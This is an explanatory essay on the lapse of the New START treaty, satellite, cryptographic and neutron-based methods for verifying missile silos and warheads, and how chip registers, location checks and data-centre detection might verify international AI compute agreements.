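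On 8 August 2022, less than six months after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it would not admit American inspectors. It blamed the travel restrictions that followed the invasion, which it said stopped Russian inspectors from reaching American bases on equal terms. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming.

The treaty's commission existed to solve practical problems such as aviation bans and visas, and the two sides arranged to meet in Cairo that November. Russia called the meeting off. It first described this as a postponement, then refused to set a new date because of American rhetoric and actions over the war, according to the Arms Control Association. Whether or not its complaint about travel had merit, Russia had by then tied inspections to the much larger dispute over the war.

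The United States tried a link of its own, declaring in September 2022 that talks on a successor treaty would depend on the return of inspections (Bugos, 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). This had no visible effect. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, offered talks without preconditions, and Russia declined that too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

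On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify that Russia was in compliance. It still thought Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

President Vladimir Putin announced three weeks later that Russia was suspending the treaty, and Russia gave formal notice on 28 February. It stopped sending declarations and notifications the same day, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and maintained that Russia was still bound by every obligation. In March it proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, but Russia rejected the proposal.

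The United States then retaliated by withholding its own detailed data from March 2023, although it published the overall totals for that month. From 1 June it stopped most notifications and began revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The State Department (2023) said the United States would still notify Russia of missile launches and major exercises, because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required it.

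### One warhead below the limit

In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit and 75 more than six months earlier. A country that close to the limit can exceed it by accident, for instance when a submarine returns from long maintenance and takes its missiles back on board.

This helps to explain the judgement in the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covered 2024. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. It called this a serious compliance concern, but did not conclude that Russia's non-compliance threatened American national security. In December 2024 Russia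 repeated that it would keep to the limits, but would not discuss the American doubts or supply information to settle them.

The two findings are consistent because a few warheads over 1,550 would breach the treaty's central obligation but make no military difference. In 2024, almost five years after the last inspection, the United States could still verify the treaty by Nitze's standard, which requires timely warning of militarily significant violations, but not by the stricter standard that the Reagan administration announced.

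The State Department maintained that inspections and declarations gave information that satellites and other sensors could not provide on their own, though it conceded that renewing them would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact Russian number. Its confidence about 2024 also drew on a fairly recent baseline, since Russia had declared its total in 2022 and Americans had been counting warheads on Russian missiles until 2020.

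### Expiry and the reported informal deal

The treaty allowed only one extension, so any limits after 5 February 2026 would need a new agreement or an informal promise. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. President Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea", but in an interview published in January he said "if it expires, it expires" and that he would get a better agreement, according to NTI. Just before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply.

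On the day the treaty lapsed, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to an arrangement to keep observing it. The headline overstated the story, in which two sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the draft. Under the reported plan, the two countries would observe the limits for at least six months while talks began on a new treaty. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that the two sides had discussed this, but American officials did not. Trump wrote the same day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

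Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He said he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to do so. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement, RFE/RL reported.

This left a conditional Russian promise and no American one. Neither country could check the other's warhead numbers as the treaty had allowed. That made Lavrov's condition hard to apply, because Russia would have to decide, without an American declaration or inspecting an American silo, whether the United States was over the limit of 1,550.

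The meetings in Abu Dhabi produced one firm result, an agreement to restore a high-level dialogue between the two countries' armed forces that had been suspended since 2021 (Associated Press, 2026). The dialogue may help prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, but it does not replace the commission that handled disputes over what inspectors saw.

### Talks about talks, February to November 2026

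The American government wanted the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones New START left out, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but Yeaw described the American proposal in February as multilateral. China refused to take part. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said Russia and the United States had to cut their much larger forces first, and urged Washington to accept the Russian offer.

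Russian officials described talks as both urgent and premature for the rest of the year. In June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the United States had signalled interest in discussing some strategic questions, possibly between the two countries alone, but that a full dialogue would require it to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). In late September Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday", because replacing New START would take experts long and meticulous work (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Three weeks later Moscow still saw no basis for resuming a dialogue with Washington (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

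Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. Trump spoke of exploring reductions in all three arsenals. Xi called for nuclear weapons to be completely banned and destroyed, according to Kommersant's *Путин, Си и Трамп* (2026). In a joint declaration, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

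Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration set no date for this dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The next day Ryabkov said the meeting might bring detailed work on the subject closer, but he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States or among the three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

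In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball judged the declaration useful but far too weak. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022 and had gone further by stating a shared wish for progress on disarmament. The five had been holding formal discussions on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control. Kimball proposed that they freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The second promise would address the most immediate danger, but it is also harder to check by satellite.

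### What each side can no longer know

American satellites can still count Russian silos, but the 2025 State Department report described what they cannot replace.

Twice a year, Russia used to declare its total number of deployed warheads and how many were on the missiles at each base. The prospect of inspection gave it a reason to be truthful. Without declarations or inspections, the United States has no official number to check, and Russia doesn't risk being caught in a lie.

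The notifications had kept the count current between declarations. When Russia reported moving a missile from its silo to storage, or removing a submarine's missiles for a long overhaul, American analysts could subtract those missiles' warheads from the total. Now they may see the submarine in dock but must estimate how many warheads its missiles carried, and how many they carry when it returns to sea. Each unexplained change adds to the uncertainty about the whole force.

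Russia has lost the same information about the United States. American budget documents and congressional testimony replace only part of it, because they would not show how many reentry vehicles a particular missile carries.

New START had renewed the 1972 promises against interference and concealment. When the treaty expired, each side also lost this legal protection for its remaining means of verification.

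The old records will also become harder to use. By December 2026, more than four years had passed since Russia's last declaration and more than six and a half since the last inspection. If the two governments agreed on new limits, each would have to make a new declaration of its whole force and let the other's inspectors check it base by base, as they had done under the INF Treaty in 1988 and START I in 1995.

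## Newer methods for checking silos and warheads, 2014–2026

American and Russian analysts can still use each other's old declarations, but outsiders studying China have none, because China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has also built more new silos since 2020 than any other country, so researchers looking for better ways to check silos now consider China as well as Russia and the United States.

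### Three silo fields in the Chinese desert

In 2021, researchers outside government used commercial satellite images to find three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern China. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth disclosed the first, near Yumen, at the end of June. The Federation of American Scientists announced a second, near Hami, in July. Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, reported a third, near Yulin, in August.

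Morić and Korda (2025) explain in *Inspections without Inspectors* why silos are easy to recognise from above. Builders usually put them far from cities, and the basic design is nearly 70 years old and much the same everywhere. Digging a hole the size of a Minuteman silo leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside it. Chinese construction crews also worked under dome-shaped shelters like those analysts had already seen at Jilantai, a missile training area.

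Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimates in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. They count 320 silos, spaced about three kilometres apart, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. China is also adding 30 silos for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile. Together, these 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs.

The number of missiles inside is much less certain. In March 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* estimated that China had loaded around 30 of the new silos. That December the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100, or about a third (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). Kristensen and colleagues then searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. Korda (2026) suggested in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down)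 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's figure might come mainly from informants or intercepted communications.

A rough calculation shows how surprising the lack of pictures is. Suppose satellites photograph each silo once a week at a random time, and loading takes twelve hours, as Edenburn and Trost assumed for the Russian SS-18. Each loading then has a 7 per cent chance of appearing in a picture (0.5 ÷ 7), so 100 loadings should produce about seven pictures of loading. Finding almost none would be surprising if crews worked at random times. But satellite orbits are predictable, and ordinary cameras can't see at night or through cloud. Either the Pentagon's estimate is too high or the crews timed their work to avoid being photographed, and we can't tell which from the images.

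Covers add to the difficulty. In April and May 2024, camouflage structures covered more than 30 silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues judged the structures too low for a crew to load a missile underneath. They thought workers were probably repairing silo lids, whose faults American intelligence had blamed on corruption.

Even a silo that holds a missile may not hold a warhead, because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. Uncertainty about the silos also affects estimates of the whole arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's figure, but they could reach that total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos.

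### Opening silos for satellites

In November 2025, three months before New START expired, Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits, resume declarations and notifications, and replace inspectors with satellites. Each side would help the other's satellites, whereas the SALT agreements had only forbidden obstructing them. Morić and Korda call this approach "cooperative technical means".

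To check whether a silo held a missile, the inspecting country would choose the silo and a period, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. To check the number of warheads, a crew would take the front section off the chosen missile, remove the shroud and leave the reentry vehicles in view of the satellite. The crew could protect them with a soft cover until the satellite arrived.

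Whether this would work depends largely on image resolution. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, each pixel covers a patch of ground 30 centimetres across. The table gives the requirements Morić and Korda describe.

| Task | Resolution needed | Can commercial satellites do it? |
|---|---|---|
| See the vehicles and equipment that load a silo | 2.5 to 4.5 metres | Yes |
| See that a silo door is open | 1.2 to 2.5 metres | Yes |
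| Tell whether an open silo holds a missile | Probably about 10 centimetres, in good weather | Uncertain at 30 centimetres |
| Count exposed reentry vehicles | "Very high", with no figure given | Not shown |

Government satellites can take images with a resolution of about 10 centimetres. This became public in August 2019, when President Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch and amateurs identified the American satellite that took it. Two commercial companies sell images sharpened by software to the equivalent of 15 centimetres, and a third received an American licence in 2021 to sell images at about 10 centimetres.

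Counting reentry vehicles is the most demanding task. A Minuteman III is about 1.7 metres wide, so its front section would be at most six pixels across at 30-centimetre resolution and 17 at 10-centimetre resolution. Three reentry vehicles might blur together at 30 centimetres but be distinguishable at 10. An American government table from 1996, which Morić and Korda reprint, gives three centimetres as the resolution needed to describe nuclear weapon components in detail, including counting them. That may be too strict here, since the host would be trying to make the reentry vehicles visible.

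Morić and Korda acknowledge that a satellite can't tell a warhead from a decoy, and conclude that its count would be an upper limit. If three cones are visible on a missile, it carries at most three warheads. New START's count had the same limitation, so the greater loss would be to the host, which could no longer use the treaty's neutron test to show that an object was harmless and should not count.

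But the upper limit holds only if the crew displays every cone. New START inspectors watched the edge of the silo and searched the room where the crew worked, and a satellite that passes over in minutes can do neither. Morić and Korda reply that the host would not learn which missile had been chosen until it was too late to change its load. Yet the crew would have to take off the front section and the shroud for the display anyway, and could perhaps then remove a cone and hide it before the satellite arrived. Hidden cones seem a worse problem than decoys, which can only make the count too high.

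A host could also fake the view from a camera looking into a silo, for example with an inflatable missile or a false floor. Morić and Korda suggest lighting the shaft, painting the missile's shroud a distinctive colour, or putting radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures would make an honest display clearer, but a host that wanted to cheat could copy most of them.

They argue that covers would no longer be necessary, because a satellite hundreds of kilometres away could not measure a reentry vehicle well enough to reveal its secrets. American laboratories have already published clearer photographs than such a satellite could take. However, any other country with a good satellite could also watch, and the two militaries may not agree to remove the cloth covers, since they argued for years over how one should fit.

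The main advantage of remote checks is that they would disrupt a base much less, so a treaty could allow more of them. Thirty checks a year would achieve in one year what ten a year would achieve in three. That assumes each remote count is as reliable as one made from five metres away, which nobody has yet shown. The evidence so far consists mostly of existing photographs. One shows a submarine with its hatches open and five bumps that could be either missile canisters or protective seals.

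### Showing that silos are empty without a treaty

*Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes "demonstrative verification", which requires neither another country's participation nor its inspectors. A state makes a public promise and then uses a procedure that anyone can follow to prove that it is keeping the promise. In the report's main example, a state with 300 silos promises to put missiles in no more than 100 of them.

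The state has to show that 200 silos are empty without revealing which ones hold missiles. The procedure uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Anyone with the text can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text, and changing a single letter gives a different hash. It works as follows:

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
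2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos, adding a long random number to each line, and publishes the hash of every line. Without the random numbers, an outsider could hash all 300 names and see which ones matched.
3. Every six months, on the day before a date fixed in advance, a public source of random numbers picks two of the 200 lines.
4. The state reveals those two lines, and anyone can check that they produce the published hashes.
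5. Another random number picks one of the two silos, and the next day the state shows that it is empty.

The random numbers must come from a source that the state can't control. Patton and Podvig suggest a service at the University of Chile, which generates them partly from earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport data. In their worked example, the numbers pick lines 142 and 138, which turn out to be silos E-15 and D-96. The last draw selects D-96.

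The state could then leave the silo door open for a long time. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a state would be unlikely to leave them exposed to the weather. A satellite can also see an open door far more easily than the bottom of a shaft. Alternatively, an official could film the opening live, starting at a recognisable place such as the garrison and filming without a break all the way to the silo. A live radio broadcast in the background would confirm the time. The crew could also paint a pattern on the ground beside the silo for satellites to photograph in the following days.

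#### How a state could cheat

Suppose the state secretly has 150 missiles in its silos, so only 150 are empty. Patton and Podvig argue that to pass, it would have to remove 50 missiles before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, and that satellites would probably notice these 100 operations every six months. But the state could also falsify the list.

The state might list 50 loaded silos as empty. Each demonstration would have a one in four chance of picking one of them, so ten demonstrations over five years would have a 94 per cent chance of exposing the state (1 − 0.75^10). However, the state would have a day after the draw to empty the chosen silo. Patton and Podvig consider this too short, but they estimate that removing the front section would take several hours and removing the rest of the missile several more. A crew standing by might finish in time, so holding the draw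 only a few hours before the demonstration would be safer.

A state could cheat more cleverly by listing 50 of the empty silos twice. Every silo on the list would then be empty, so every demonstration would succeed. The procedure draws two lines rather than one to catch such repeats, but the chance of drawing the same silo twice is only about one in 400 each time, or 5 per cent over ten years. If the state had to keep the same list for all ten years, observers could compare all the revealed lines and would have a better than 80 per cent chance of finding a repeat. But the procedure lets the state issue a new list whenever it likes, so that it can move its missiles. Publishing one hash for each named silo would prevent repeats, but then the draw would sometimes reveal where a missile was.

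This weakness looks fixable, and the method has the advantage that a state could start using it immediately, without negotiating with anyone. Patton and Podvig mention China, which could use it to show that most of its new silos are empty in peacetime. China would first have to publish a list of silos whose existence it has barely acknowledged. The demonstrations also wouldn't show how many warheads are on the missiles in the other silos, and they wouldn't cover missiles on trucks and submarines.

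So far the method is only a proposal. Patton and Podvig outline a field trial, ideally at one of the 50 empty Minuteman silos in the United States, or else at a training silo or an old launch silo in Kazakhstan.

### Confirming that a site holds no warheads

New START did not cover stored warheads. A later treaty might require both countries to move them away from their missile bases, so that loading them onto missiles would take longer. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the bunkers where the warheads had been stored were empty. UNIDIR rehearsed such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence base near Menzingen, Switzerland, with the Swiss army playing a large part. The exercise was designed around shorter-range nuclear weapons, but the procedure would be much the same for the warheads of silo-based missiles.

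Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, describes an experiment with six inspectors, six hosts and six observers. The base measured about 600 by 400 metres and had 32 hardened bunkers. The hosts supplied a site plan showing which buildings could hold a nuclear weapon, and the inspectors walked around the base for a little over an hour to check the plan.

The inspectors found several structures missing from the plan. One was a bunker that looked just like the declared storage bunkers. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to let the inspectors in, so they measured its door, took an instant photograph and recorded a challenge for the treaty's imaginary commission to settle. They also challenged a bunker that the hosts had classed as an auxiliary building. Other questions had simpler answers. For example, one suspicious outbuilding was a toilet.

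The inspectors then chose two bunkers to enter. The containers and equipment inside fell into categories, each with its own test:

- Inspectors could look over, and sometimes inside, objects that the host did not consider sensitive.
- For closed containers too small to hold much shielding, they used a neutron detector.
- Larger containers might hide a warhead behind shielding, so inspectors used a radiation source of their own to check for it.
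- For a covered model of an underground weapon vault, they measured the outside and had the hosts push in the cover to show that there was nothing behind it.

New START's neutron test would not have been enough for the larger containers, because it was meant for unshielded objects on the front of a missile. Cruder methods also proved useful. One inspector lifted part of a pallet with a container on it, which suggested that the load weighed less than 100 kilograms and was unlikely to include a nuclear weapon. Another container sounded hollow when a host tapped it.

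The radiation test on one container confirmed that it held no nuclear material, but the test on another recorded an anomaly. The inspectors therefore reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, although the Swiss army base had none. In a real inspection, their governments would have had to resolve the question using the satellite evidence and the hosts' behaviour. Podvig considers the hosts' behaviour especially informative because inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and a refusal to explain something has usually been a better warning.

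A host could defeat this kind of inspection by moving the weapons out before the inspectors arrived. At Menzingen, the inspectors announced their visit about 43 hours before they named the site. Podvig assumes a cheating host would start clearing every site it might have to show as soon as it received the first notice, and he relies on satellites to detect the convoys. Morić and Korda are less hopeful, because satellites do not yet watch any site continuously and have only occasionally spotted nuclear convoys. Inspectors could also miss weapons at a site the host never declared.

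### Comparing two warheads without seeing inside them

Confirming that something is a nuclear warhead is harder than confirming that it isn't, because most of the convincing evidence is secret. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this problem in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their protocol, the statement is that two warheads are the same.

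They explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He learns that the cups match, but not that they held 30. If the cups held different numbers and Alice filled the buckets to make up the difference, Bob would pair them wrongly half the time and see that the totals were off. After five rounds, she would have a 1 in 32 chance of not being caught.

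The real system uses neutrons instead of marbles. A machine fires fast neutrons through a warhead at a bank of detectors. Fewer neutrons get through where the warhead is thick or dense, so the detectors would normally record a picture of its design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts that they all end at the same total.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. If the host expects 300 neutrons to reach one detector and 800 to reach another, it preloads them with about 700 and 200. A matching warhead brings both to about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If someone has removed material from the warhead, perhaps 400 neutrons reach the first detector, which then shows 1,100. The standard deviation of a count of 1,000 is about 32 (its square root), so the excess of 100 is about three standard deviations and would stand out.

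The random variation in the sum doesn't reveal how much of it was preloaded. A count of 800 varies more than a count of 300, but the preloaded counts vary randomly too, so the sum always varies as much as any other count of 1,000. The inspectors choose which set of preloaded detectors goes with which warhead, as Bob did with the buckets, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake.

The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They record without electronics, which removes one place where either side could hide a way to cheat.

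Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the method in computer simulations of a non-nuclear object, and it detected when lead had replaced tungsten. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of small aluminium and steel cubes. It showed whether two arrangements matched without revealing how the cubes were arranged. Comparing metal cubes is much simpler than inspecting a warhead on a military base, where safety rules would complicate every step.

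In a silo inspection, the method would show that an object taken from one missile was the same as a warhead from another, which a count of covered cones cannot do. It could also show that the objects going into a dismantling plant were real warheads. But it would require far more access than New START did. Crews would have to remove each warhead from its missile and place it in front of a neutron source, in exactly the same position as the one before it. Even a small misalignment would spoil the blank picture and might reveal part of the warhead's design.

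Fast neutrons also pass through different forms of uranium in nearly the same way, so a host might replace weapons-grade uranium with a cheaper kind. Detectors placed to the side can help by counting the extra neutrons that weapons-grade uranium gives off when struck.

The most basic difficulty is that the method only compares warheads with a reference warhead, so if the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a deployed missile picked at random without warning, since a country would be reluctant to fill its silos with dummies to deceive them. They would then have to keep the reference under joint seal for as long as the treaty lasted, and they could obtain it only if the host let them return to an open silo.

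## Adapting the method to AI chips and data centres

A missile in a silo has one purpose, and New START's inspectors could learn most of what the treaty required by counting the cones on top of it. An inspector could also count the chips in a data centre, but the count would not answer the main question, which is how they are being used. The same chips might be training a prohibited model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, and they would look identical in each case. Researchers who design checks for AI agreements have therefore borrowed the silo method's ways of tracking objects, but have had to look elsewhere for ways to check what the chips are doing.

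### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could cap the number of AI chips each side holds, cap the size of a training run, or restrict particular kinds of development.

Chips vary greatly in speed, so a cap on chips needs a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, measures computing power in units of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

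The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, which engineers call FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which cap the size of training runs. Aaron Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the strictest cap, 10^24 operations, and would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Al Ramiah and others chose 10^25. Miotti and others chose 10^27, as did Aguirre, and both proposals would require a licence for runs above 10^25.

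The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach each cap if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

| Cap on a training run | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 days | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 operations | 8 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 operations | 800 years | 8 years | 29 days |

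Inspectors could enforce the loosest cap by concentrating on the few owners with hundreds of thousands of chips, but to enforce the strictest they would have to look for sets of chips small enough to fit in a single room.

Restrictions on kinds of development are more varied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, stopping work on a model while its risks are unmanageable, and limiting the use of weapons data in training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests requiring that models' written reasoning stay in a form people can monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, including limits on training with text that other AI models wrote.

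Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work is the same whichever of these rules a treaty adopts. Inspectors must first establish which models, data and code the chips really used, and can then run the tests the rule requires.

### Accounting for every chip

The closest counterpart to New START's database is a register of chips. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how one could work, mostly with methods already used in arms control. Baker meant this to show that it could be done, not as a policy recommendation.

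Each state would report every advanced AI chip on its territory, with its location, specifications and unique identifier. It would also report the machines that make such chips. It could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. The table compares the main elements of this and later proposals with what inspectors did at missile bases.

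| For missiles | Proposed for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bases, silos and missiles | Declared data centres and chips | Millions of items instead of hundreds |
| Serial number on each missile | Identifier on each chip | Chips are easy to move and replace |
| Short-notice visit to check one missile | Short-notice visit to check a random sample of chips | Hundreds of checks on one visit |
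| Count of covered reentry vehicles | Checks on what the chips computed | Nothing visible to count |
| Permanent watch at a missile factory | Instruments and gate checks at chip factories | Only a few factories make the best chips |
| Satellites that count silos | Satellites that look for large cooling equipment | Small data centres look like other buildings |
| Witnessed destruction of missiles | Witnessed destruction of old chips | Old chips lose their value anyway |

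A state that wanted secret computing power would have to get chips to a place it had not declared. Baker went through the ways it might do this and matched each with countermeasures:

- **Under-reporting production.** Instruments on the chip-making machines would record output, and inspectors would check purchases of materials and watch the factory gates, as Americans did at Votkinsk.
- **Hiding extra machines in a declared factory.** Inspectors would compare the building with its plans and look for secret rooms.
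- **Building a secret factory.** Satellites might see the construction, and suppliers' sales records might show where equipment had gone. Inspectors could then demand to see the site.
- **Removing chips from a data centre.** Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Cameras would watch the rooms between visits.
- **Diverting chips on the road.** Cameras would travel with the shipment, and the next random check at its destination might find chips missing.
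- **Pretending to destroy old chips.** Inspectors would watch, or the owner would have to store the chips until they were obsolete.

A warehouse could try to evade the random checks by claiming it had shipped the requested chips the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposed requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive.

Looking on the shelves for chips listed in the register would catch missing chips but not unregistered ones. Inspectors would therefore also count the chips in a room, choose some, and look for their identifiers in the register. They would search areas that supposedly held no chips, and watch the exits, as New START inspectors did, so that staff could not carry chips from one room to another ahead of them.

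Baker counted at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips, and tentatively considered the system highly reliable. That seems fair for chips made after the agreement begins. It is less convincing for chips made earlier, because they never passed through a monitored factory and the register would have to start with whatever their owners chose to declare.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the existing stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it would have passed 30 million by November. About 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so American sites would make up most of the register.

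#### Locating a chip from a distance

Visiting chips is slow, so several researchers have looked for ways to locate them remotely. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key that the owner can't copy, so that another machine can't answer in its place.

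CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this method the most practical for enforcing American export controls, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns of significant shortcomings that earlier discussion had neglected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and timing checks as new but not invasive. Timing checks cover only chips that respond, so they can show that a registered chip has probably moved but not that an unregistered one exists.

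### Finding undeclared data centres

The largest data centres are as hard to hide as a silo field. Epoch AI's analysts identify them from satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements, much as outside researchers found the Chinese silo fields. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated in November that the computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 was still the largest by computing capacity, and Epoch AI expects it to have the computing capacity of about 1.8 million H100s when complete.

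Smaller data centres are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect one that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because its cooling towers or large chillers are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel or hospital. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

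The evidence for these limits is thin. Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for data centres, and it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a site that a state was trying to hide might be harder to find than those in Clymer's sample, whose owners had no reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

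Electricity records aren't enough to identify AI data centres either. There may be between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power day and night.

Satellites are a reasonable check on the loosest caps but almost no help with the strictest. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, and someone would probably have revealed it by then, but it could exceed 10^24 in three days. Even the container with 100 H100s could exceed 10^24 within a year. This may be why the MIRI proposal calls for monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach 10^24.

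Koopmanschap and Barten propose controlling the supply of chips. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the fast memory they need. If inspectors track every new chip from these factories, they need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch estimates that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips could be traced to an owner. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That roughly limits the size of any secret site, but a site at the limit would be as large as the biggest declared data centres today.

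Nuclear history suggests that inspectors would need help with this search. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. Baker found that in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely led it to the facilities. The IAEA is in some ways a closer model for AI than New START, since it keeps accounts of a material with both civilian and military uses. For this reason, Krawec (2026) goes through the agency's tools one at a time in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

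### Sampling for altered chips

Finding a chip at its registered location does not show that it works according to its declared design. If an agreement relied on chips to record their own activity, an owner might alter some so that they kept false records or none.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner has altered 1 per cent of them. By the same formula as for overloaded missiles, the chance that inspectors find at least one altered chip among 300 is:

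1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

Inspectors could check only ten missiles a year, but they could check 300 chips in a single visit, so they could detect violations involving a much smaller fraction of the total. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If the owner altered only 100 of the 100,000 chips, or 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one.

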